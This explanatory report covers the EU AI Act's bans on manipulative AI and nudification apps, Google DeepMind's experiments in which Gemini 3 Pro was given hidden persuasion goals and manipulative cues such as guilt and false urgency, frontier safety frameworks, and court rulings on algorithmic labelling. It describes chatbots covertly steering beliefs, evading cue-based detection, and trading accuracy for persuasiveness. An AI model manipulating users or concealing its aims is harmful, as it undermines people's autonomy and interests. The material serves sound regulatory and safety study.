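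The nudification ban applies to realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The European Parliament and Council cite lasting psychological harm in the preamble as a reason for the ban, but the article does not make harm a condition. If a man uses an app to undress a colleague's photograph and deletes the image before anyone sees it, he has still used the colleague's likeness without permission, and the app's provider can still be liable for selling the app.

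Providers are liable if the system is intended to make such images, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers are liable only if they use a system to make such images. A regulator can check much of this directly by entering prompts, looking at the images and asking for records of consent.

Manipulation is harder to ban in the same way, because a transcript may not show whether a reproach bypassed someone's reasoning or made a fair point. People also influence one another all the time without explicit consent, whereas there are few good reasons to make a realistic nude image of someone who has not agreed to it. Still, legislators chose to set a harm threshold for manipulation, as the original Article 5 also included bans without one. For instance, companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately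 collecting photographs from the internet, and employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks any of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes national market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, as the main enforcers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave more of this work to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines. The Office would normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while a national authority would still supervise a small companion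 app that licenses someone else's model.

Anyone can file a complaint, but users who want compensation have to rely on liability law. The AI Office can order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them. This power matters in manipulation cases because the company usually holds the best evidence of how its users behave.

No authority appears to have issued a decision under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The Act's first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns the hacking of outside organisations by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, not manipulation. Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification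 apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also started questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms.

The lack of decisions is weak evidence that the harm threshold is too high. The ban is almost two years old, but the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the procedural rules for the AI Office's fines, which were still a draft in October. A regulator with a strong case might not have had time to finish it.

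### Arguments for and against the threshold

Supporters of the threshold can say that it leaves room for lawful persuasion. Advertisers, campaigners and doctors try to change people's decisions, often by appealing to emotion. A company needs to know in advance which of its messages could cost it 7% of its turnover. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion, which is open and respects people's ability to choose, from manipulation, which is usually covert and exploits their weaknesses.

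However, that distinction already excludes honest advertisements, which use no banned technique and so fail the second condition whether or not anyone is harmed. The harm threshold is more useful as protection against mistakes. Regulators will sometimes mistake an emotional appeal for manipulation, and also requiring serious harm makes them less likely to impose a huge fine for something harmless. It also keeps them from spending time on false product reviews and flattering profile pictures.

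The argument from legal certainty is weaker. A developer cannot calculate whether a harm is significant from five groups of unweighted factors, and the European Commission concedes that psychological harm is difficult to measure. Courts have applied the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for years without a threshold of significant harm. They ask how an average consumer would probably react. That test is vague too, but judges have made it more predictable by deciding cases.

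The threshold also gives companies an incentive to hide manipulation better, as a definition based on distress does, because hiding it can reduce their legal risk. The words "reasonably likely" help a little, because a regulator can act before harm occurs, but someone still has to predict an injury or a loss.

Legislators could keep the threshold for the largest fines and add a lesser offence for manipulation that distorts an important decision without causing significant harm. This would cover the misled voter but lead to more disputes about what counts as manipulation. Legislators could also ban specific practices, as they did with nudification. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A similar list for AI might include posing as a human to win someone's trust, or reproaching users who try to end a conversation. The list would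 need regular updates because companies would find ways around some entries, but a regulator could enforce it by reading transcripts.

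## Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation by a chatbot

To enforce the EU's ban on manipulative AI, a regulator has to show that a system used a banned technique and that serious harm followed or was likely. This would be easier if manipulative techniques reliably changed people's decisions, because scaremongering and guilt-tripping can be found in a transcript. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether they do. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and used the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model changed many people's minds, but using more manipulative techniques did not consistently make it more successful.

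### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which has open goals and offers evidence that people can examine for themselves.

On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails, because it undermines people's ability to make their own decisions. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what someone believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

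Suppose a chatbot tells a saver that her children will never forgive her unless she moves her money into a risky fund. If she ignores it, she suffers only process harm. If she moves the money and the fund collapses, she suffers outcome harm as well. If the fund doubles in value, she is richer, but the chatbot has still manipulated her. An honest adviser who recommended the same fund on good evidence might also lose her money, but would cause no process harm.

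To measure process harm, the researchers calculated the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model did the labelling. As a stand-in for outcome harm, the researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour.

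### What the participants did

The nine studies covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of the three countries. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
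- **Covert goal only.** The chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards.** Participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

People in the two chatbot groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. Afterwards, everyone had two chances to act on their opinion.

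| Subject | Choice | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as ending federal funding for US public broadcasters | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus in the same split |
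| Health | Choose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that can cause grogginess and a slower, gentler one | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, the participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers explained the deceptions to them afterwards.

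### How many people changed their minds

A belief "flipped" if someone began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. It "strengthened" if someone began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. These percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, with all three countries combined.

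| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
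| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which can make differences sound larger than percentages do. In finance, 316 people's beliefs strengthened after talking to the manipulating chatbot and 328 people's did not, so the odds were about 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99 to 489, or about 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.8, the largest in the study. But beliefs strengthened for 49% of people with the chatbot and 17% with the cards, so strengthening was slightly less than three times as common with the chatbot.

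The manipulating chatbot's odds ratios for flipped beliefs were 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in policy and 1.4 in health. Effects on behaviour were smaller. Both chatbots led significantly more people to sign the petition and to invest their bonus, but the differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials could easily be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They acknowledge that the cards explain part of this ranking. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, while the finance cards strengthened few people's beliefs. With the manipulating chatbot, beliefs strengthened more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). A developer who concluded from the odds ratios that health chatbots need less scrutiny would be relying partly on how persuasive the cards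 were.

On health topics, the chatbot given only a covert goal strengthened the beliefs of fewer people than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Outcomes varied by country on all 12 combinations of subject and measure. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in the policy and health tasks, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to the campaign groups.

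Akbulut and colleagues infer that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. That is plausible, but these tests combined participants who used the chatbot with those who read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions in either group. To show that the chatbot's influence varied, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the chatbot and card groups across countries, but they do not publish odds ratios by country.

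### More manipulative cues, similar results

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. But it flipped 49% of opposing beliefs with the instructions and 46% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates for petitions and donations were almost identical in the two conditions.

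The pattern was different in finance and health. When instructed to manipulate, the chatbot strengthened significantly more beliefs in finance, and strengthened and flipped more beliefs in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the labelling model's accuracy, so they cannot say whether extra cues caused the difference in the other two subjects.

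People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Guilt-tripping may backfire, or the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The correlations fit both explanations, and a few may be due to chance because the researchers did not correct for testing many at once.

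The labels are also imperfect. The labelling model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly borderline cases. Experts agreed with the model more than with lay raters, but even that agreement was weak. Such errors could easily distort the figures for individual cues, but they seem less likely to account for the whole threefold gap between the two chatbots.

### What a regulator could learn from one measure

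Suppose two investment apps each persuade about half of their customers to switch funds, but one uses manipulative cues in 30% of its replies and the other in 9%. A regulator who saw only the transcripts would consider the first app more than three times as bad, but would rate the two the same if they saw only how many customers switched.

If manipulation is harmful in itself, the transcripts are enough to show that the first app is worse. But if harm depends on what happens to customers, counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring those effects. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped to find a strong association between cues and effects, which would let developers predict a model's effects on people from its behaviour before release, but their results give little support for this.

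Counting cues would also be easy to evade, because a hidden goal is not among the eight cues. A company could remove every cue from its chatbot and still have it hide its goal. In the policy studies, 91% of the replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal contained no cue, yet hiding the goal meant that the chatbot did not meet the researchers' definition of rational persuasion. Participants did not seem to notice. They gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective, although its job was to argue for one side.

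A regulator could deal with part of this problem by asking for the chatbot's instructions, which would reveal any goal written in them. To detect a tendency the model had learned in training, such as flattering users, the regulator would also need transcripts and evidence about outcomes.

### Good advice and bad advice look the same

The outcome measure also counts honest persuasion. Someone who changed their mind about facial recognition because the chatbot gave them a good reason counts the same as someone it frightened into doing so. The researchers acknowledge this and therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

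The comparison with cards cannot isolate the effect of manipulation, because it compares a conversation with a few paragraphs of text. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, talking to the chatbot may have helped people engage with the technical details. A better comparison would be a chatbot that argues for the same conclusion, discloses that aim and uses only sound evidence. If a chatbot that hid its aim persuaded no more people than this one, its effect on beliefs would be hard to attribute to manipulation.

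The study also does not establish that anyone's new belief was bad for them. The researchers chose the direction of persuasion at random, so some participants heard the case for the stable fund and others the case for the risky one, and neither fund was clearly the wrong choice. The researchers measured only the change in participants, but their definition of outcome harm also requires the change to be against the person's interests.

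Future experiments could fix this by including a clearly worse option, such as the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds. Anyone a chatbot steered to that fund would be worse off by any reasonable standard. Such an option would be much harder to find for public policy, where people disagree about which answer is worse.

### Harm that researchers cannot cause

Participants in the American and British finance studies believed that a bad investment could cost them half of a $1 or £1 bonus. That loss is far below "significant harm", the threshold in the EU's ban. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. An ethics board should not approve a study that tries to bankrupt people or make them suicidal, so researchers cannot use experiments of this kind to directly observe harm that meets the ban's threshold.

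Medical researchers face a similar problem and often measure something that predicts the harm. A trial of a heart drug might track blood pressure, because other studies have shown that high blood pressure leads to strokes. No comparable evidence connects a willingness to risk a dollar in an experiment with a willingness to risk one's savings on a chatbot's advice.

The experiments could overstate or understate how much chatbots manipulate people in everyday use. People may give up a small bonus far more readily than their own money. Participants in the policy studies also could not leave the browser window to check what they read, and everyone gave their final opinion straight after a conversation about a single topic. When Velez and colleagues hid political arguments in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, opinions barely changed. On the other hand, a companion app may have months to learn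 what makes a lonely user feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, where some of the most serious cases seem likely to arise.

Small effects are still worth studying because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. In the policy studies, the chatbot with only a covert goal changed the minds of about 14 more opponents in every 100 than the cards did. If that held for a million opponents, about 140,000 more would change their minds. It is doubtful, though, whether many small effects can amount to significant harm under the European Commission's guidelines.

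### Persuading people with many factual claims

The eight cues are mostly forms of emotional and social pressure, but chatbots may persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on political issues with almost 77,000 participants. The researchers randomly assigned the models' instructions, counted the factual claims the models made, and compared the counts with participants' opinions afterwards. Instructions that produced more claims tended to change more minds. Personalising the arguments made little difference, as in the Zurich experiment.

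Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation across conversations. But it does not prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion, since an instruction to give more facts may also change a model's tone or the structure of its argument.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Suppose one chatbot makes 10 claims, 90% of them true, and another makes 25 claims, 80% of them true. The second is only ten percentage points less accurate, but it tells the user five falsehoods instead of one, and the user would need to check 25 claims to find them.

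It is unclear whether this is manipulation. The user is weighing evidence, as in rational persuasion, but some of the evidence is false and there is too much of it to check. A cue count would miss most of these falsehoods, because a wrong statistic about school funding involves no guilt, fear or false promise. The EU's ban might not cover them either, since the European Commission says that unintended false statements by generative AI may not count as deceptive. That defence would be weaker for a developer that trained a model to be persuasive and knew that it had become less accurate.

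### Google DeepMind's threshold

AI companies use such measurements to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). As of July 2026, the newest version of the framework listed by the company was 3.1, from April 2026.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. The company calls this level exploratory. Before releasing such a model to the public, it would prepare a safety case and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of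 the model, partly because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

"Severe scale" is a much higher threshold than significant harm to one person. The 2026 version added lower levels, covering significant but less than severe harm, for some other risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. A model that drove a few hundred users into debt might break European law without coming near the company's threshold.

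Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. The company ran an earlier experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, and the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs and behaviour. The company relied mainly on the result for beliefs and behaviour because its framework focuses on outcome harm, and it concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

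Relying on outcomes is reasonable, given how poorly cues predicted success in the larger study. But a new version of a model can then be more manipulative than the last without triggering any safeguards under the framework, as long as it is no more successful. A study of 610 people could also miss a modest increase in persuasiveness. Google DeepMind says the results did not come near its "alert threshold", a warning level set below the critical one, but the report does not give the value, so outsiders cannot tell how persuasive a model would have to be to reach it.

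Google DeepMind still uses this approach. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the critical level for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

Other researchers measure whether a model will try to persuade people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion, on topics that included radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics. Outside testers working with Google DeepMind sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts, on topics including extremism and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Different prompts and scoring may explain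 the disagreement. A company can correct a model's willingness to argue for something terrible, which is a fault, without first proving that the model convinced anyone.

### The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's change of policy

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every developer following the Code's safety chapter must assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

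The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This is broader than the ban in Article 5, because distorted beliefs can count even if nobody acts on them. The Code also mentions threats to democratic processes, so a general-purpose model that could mislead thousands of voters would be a natural subject for an assessment. But the duty to assess falls on the model's developer, so a small company that built an election chatbot on someone else's model would not have to carry out an assessment.

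Developers also set their own risk levels under the Code and justify them to the AI Office, so their conclusions may be as hard to compare as those under the draft European standard on risk management. The AI Office could make comparison easier by asking developers to run the same experiment, with the same cards and questions, since the choice of cards alone can change which subject looks most dangerous.

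OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google DeepMind's framework, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks and graded it from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

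Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from its secondary list of risks that need more research. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the framework, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Google DeepMind added its own threshold five months later.

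OpenAI's approach is reasonable in some ways. A capability threshold suits a danger such as help building a weapon, where the ability itself is alarming. Persuasive ability is useful to teachers and doctors, so it may make more sense to regulate how people use it. But restrictions on campaigning are aimed at customers who try to influence voters. They would not help if a side effect of training made an ordinary chatbot better at changing people's minds when nobody had asked it to. Regular experiments could detect this, and OpenAI may have to run some anyway because it has signed the EU's Code.

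## Court rulings on people labelled by an algorithm

Google DeepMind's experiments show how a chatbot affects people on average, but someone who sues a company has to show what its software did to them in particular. This is hard if the software only recorded something about them. The U.S. Supreme Court considered software that had marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered an algorithm that had guessed a man's political sympathies in *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). Both courts held that breaking a law does not in itself injure the person that law protects, but they disagreed about what else that person has to prove.

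### A terrorist alert in a credit file

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check and saw an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car instead.

The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, which sold it as an add-on. Its software compared only first and last names. An earlier customer, Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, had won a lawsuit after TransUnion confused her with a Sandra Cortes Quintero born in 1971. TransUnion then began requiring an exact name match and calling it a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

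Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to take reasonable steps to keep files accurate. People can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss if an agency wilfully violates their rights under the Act. A jury awarded each person about $7,300, including punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

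The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It held that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the seven months covered by the case could sue over the inaccurate alerts, but the other 6,332 could not. Together, those 6,332 people would have received about $31 million of the reduced award.

### Concrete harm and the unsent letter

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff therefore needs a personal stake in the dispute, called standing, which requires a "concrete" harm, one that is real and not abstract. Physical injury and lost money qualify easily. An intangible harm qualifies if it closely, though not necessarily exactly, resembles one for which American courts have traditionally let people sue.

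Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found that the harm to the 1,853 resembled defamation, the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. He reasoned that being called a potential terrorist is close enough to being called a terrorist. But defamation requires the speaker to communicate the statement to someone other than its subject, and nobody had shown that TransUnion did this with the files of the 6,332. Kavanaugh compared those files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

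The plaintiffs also argued that the alerts put them at risk, since TransUnion could have sold their reports at any moment. Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has no reason to sue if he never hits her. On this view, an imminent and substantial risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm, but not damages if the harm never happens.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The woman's danger ends when she gets home, whereas the alerts stayed in the files of a company that sells them. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that such a company would sell a report. The company had sold almost a quarter of the reports in seven months.

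Kavanaugh worried more broadly that Congress could otherwise let anyone sue over any violation of the law, such as a resident of Hawaii who sues a factory for polluting someone else's land in Maine. Justice Clarence Thomas, also dissenting, answered that early American courts required plaintiffs to prove damage when a duty was owed to the whole community, but not when it was owed to an individual. The resident of Hawaii has no special claim to clean land in Maine, but TransUnion owed each of the 8,185 people accuracy in their own file. The majority objected that Congress could evade this limit by giving every American an individual right to clean air everywhere. That is a fair objection to Thomas's rule, but it applies poorly to credit files, which each concern one person.

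The result also depended on missing evidence. Everyone in the class had requested their file, and TransUnion had mailed each of them a letter about the possible match, but their lawyers presented no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had opened it. Despite the letters, Kavanaugh remarked that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their injury when they received a cheque for it. The majority left open whether distress at such a letter could be a concrete harm.

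### When the violation is the injury

The majority's historical test refers back to older law that compensated people for much more than physical injury and lost money. In *Privacy Harms*, the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022) describe how courts presume damage for certain defamatory statements, such as a false claim that someone has a sexually transmitted disease, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone believed it. In other defamation cases, a plaintiff who cannot prove damage may still win a token sum, typically one dollar.

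Lawyers call wrongs of this kind dignitary torts when they harm a person's dignity more than their body or finances. Battery, for example, includes offensive touching that causes no physical injury. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, kissing a sleeping woman is battery even if she feels nothing and does not wake. But locking someone in a room is not false imprisonment under the *Restatement* if they never notice and are not harmed. The older law therefore treats some unnoticed violations as injuries but not others.

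The law of privacy is similarly mixed. In "The Right to Privacy" (1890), Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis drew on an English case in which Prince Albert stopped a publisher from issuing a catalogue of the royal family's private etchings. The etchings were affectionate family pictures, so the complaint was about who controlled them, not about any embarrassing secret. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the American cases that followed into four wrongs:

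- intruding on someone's seclusion
- publicising embarrassing private facts
- portraying someone publicly in a false light
- using someone's name or likeness for gain

Citron and Solove report that courts readily accept distress as the only harm in such cases. They also criticize courts for treating Prosser's list as complete, though it predates modern data collection.

Intrusion on privacy can be a legal wrong even if nobody sees or hears anything private. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), New Hampshire's highest court let a couple sue a landlord who had hidden a listening device in their bedroom, without requiring proof that anyone had listened. The couple had found the device and were distressed, but the landlord had already wronged them before anyone used the information. A false credit file resembles an unsent letter if a court compares it to defamation, but comparing it to intrusion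 makes it look somewhat more like a hidden microphone. The historical test gives courts little guidance on which comparison to choose, and the choice can decide the case.

### A political label that nobody else saw

Österreichische Post began collecting information on Austrians' political sympathies in 2017. Its algorithm used social and demographic data to define target groups, whose addresses the company sold to organisations for advertising. The algorithm inferred that one lawyer had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company did not pass this on to anyone, but he found out and asked for €1,000, saying the inference had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

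The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data, but the lower courts refused him compensation because his feelings did not reach a "threshold of seriousness". Austria's supreme court asked the CJEU whether that was compatible with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage".

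The CJEU set out three conditions for compensation: a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A breach alone does not count as damage, because legislators would then have had no reason to mention the two separately. But the damage does not have to be serious, because judges would set any threshold at different levels, which would undermine a law meant to protect people equally across the EU.

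A commentary on JD Supra notes that this was a significant change for countries such as Germany, where courts had dismissed minor claims. The claimant still has to prove that what he felt was damage, and the court did not define the term. A commentary in EU Law Live agrees with critics that the judges could have been much clearer on this. Courts can no longer dismiss a trivial claim because the damage is too small, but they can still find that irritation is not damage.

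The GDPR therefore sets a much lower bar than the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which requires significant harm. The difference can be defended because compensation under the GDPR covers only the damage a person has suffered, with no need for punitive damages, whereas a company that breaks the AI ban can be fined 7% of its turnover. Regulators can also fine a company under the GDPR when nobody has suffered damage.

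The two cases might well have come out differently if each court had heard the other's case. The company never shared its label for the Austrian lawyer, so in an American federal court he could not have relied on defamation and would have had to argue that his distress was enough. Under the GDPR, those of the 6,332 Americans who had read TransUnion's letter could have described how it upset them, but those who had thrown it away unopened would have struggled in either court.

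### Fear and loss of control

European courts have since had to decide which reactions count as damage.

| Ruling | What happened | Decision on damage | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian tax agency (CJEU, 2023) | Hackers published the data of millions of people | Fear of misuse can be damage if it is well founded | The claimant sought about €510 |
| MediaMarktSaturn (CJEU, 2024) | Shop staff gave a customer's papers to a stranger, who returned them within half an hour | A purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage | None for a purely hypothetical risk |
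| Facebook data leak (German Federal Court of Justice, 2024) | Strangers harvested users' data and put it online | Losing control of data is damage, even without fear or misuse | The court suggested about €100 |
| *Bindl v Commission* (EU General Court, 2025) | A Commission website sent a visitor's internet address to Meta in the United States | Uncertainty about how his data was being handled was damage | €400 |
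| Quirin Privatbank (CJEU, 2025) | A bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person | Annoyance and fear can be damage if the person proves them | A lower court's €1,000 award was lost on appeal before the case reached the CJEU |

The Facebook ruling goes furthest, because if losing control of personal data is itself damage, almost every leak harms everyone whose data it contains, including people who never hear about it. The CJEU's wording is more cautious. In an October 2024 case about Bulgaria's commercial register, it held that a temporary loss of control can count as damage, but that the person must still show they suffered damage, however slight. It is unclear how someone could show this without describing a feeling or a consequence.

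All of these sums are small, and a claim for €100 is rarely worth a lawyer's time unless many people sue together. A million such claims would cost a company €100 million.

### Citron and Solove's autonomy harms

Citron and Solove criticise *TransUnion* for letting courts override legislators' judgment about what counts as harm. To give courts a clearer guide, they sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms, which they divide into six kinds, restrict, undermine or unduly influence people's choices.

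| Kind of autonomy harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Coercion | A clinic treats patients only if they let it use their data for marketing |
| Manipulation | A campaign uses personal data to exploit voters' biases |
| Failure to inform | An employer rejects an applicant without showing them the background check |
| Thwarted expectations | A bank sells customers' data after promising not to |
| Lack of control | A cable company keeps data that the law required it to delete |
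| Chilling effects | Users of a dating app stop disclosing their HIV status after learning that the app shared it |

Citron and Solove's list includes harms that the European Commission leaves out of its main types of significant harm. Under their list, a company could harm people by manipulating them even if they didn't lose money or become ill. However, Citron and Solove found few private lawsuits over manipulation, and they quote the legal scholar Shaun Spencer's warning that it would be hard to prove that a manipulative message caused a consumer's loss.

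Citron and Solove say that harms leave people or society worse off. A former cable customer whose old address remains on a server may be no worse off, so this comparative account may not count the customer as harmed. Citron and Solove compare incorrect data to a guest who throws your clothes on the floor and tracks dirt through the house. That guest leaves you a mess to clean up, but data that sits unused and unnoticed is closer to Ripstein's example of a stranger napping in an empty house, who wrongs the owner without obviously harming them.

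*Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) objects that widely used lists of privacy harms, including Citron and Solove's, come from American case law, while research shows that people experience these harms very differently.

Because American courts insist on tangible loss, plaintiffs have complained about things they barely care about. In one case, apps had collected iPhone users' data without consent, and the users met the harm requirement partly by pointing to drained batteries and lost storage space. A definition of harm that counts the drained battery but not the loss of privacy plainly leaves out the users' real grievance.

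### Mass lawsuits over trivial breaches

Businesses fear that if plaintiffs no longer had to show harm, lawyers could collect large sums over technical violations. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), which is part of the US Chamber of Commerce and speaks for likely defendants, calls such cases "no-injury" lawsuits. Citron and Solove accept much of the criticism. They write that many class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, amount to a shakedown, with companies paying lawyers to go away.

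Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue over the collection of fingerprints or face scans without proving any injury. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that each scan could be a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe about 9,500 employees more than $17 billion. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) blocked a claim on behalf of some four million iPhone users, worth perhaps £3 billion, because the claimant wanted damages for everyone without showing what had happened to each of them.

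But regulators rarely have the resources to replace private lawsuits. Citron and Solove report that in one year Americans made 47,704 complaints under a law against unwanted marketing calls, and the responsible agency issued 23 citations. The law also lets people sue for $500 per call. Melody Stoops bought 35 phones to catch companies breaking it, and a court dismissed her case because she had wanted the calls. She was doing work the agency had mostly left undone, though the calls hardly seem to have injured her.

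Citron and Solove propose that courts require proof of harm only when a plaintiff wants compensation. If the aim is to deter companies, a court should set total damages at the amount needed to deter them. If the aim is to fix a problem, it should order the company to fix it, for example by deleting the data. This addresses the worry about ruinous damages better than requiring harm in every case, which also blocks justified claims. But judges would have to estimate how much deterrence is enough. Illinois legislators chose a simpler fix in 2024, keeping the right to sue without injury but limiting each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

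### A chatbot that profiles its user and never acts

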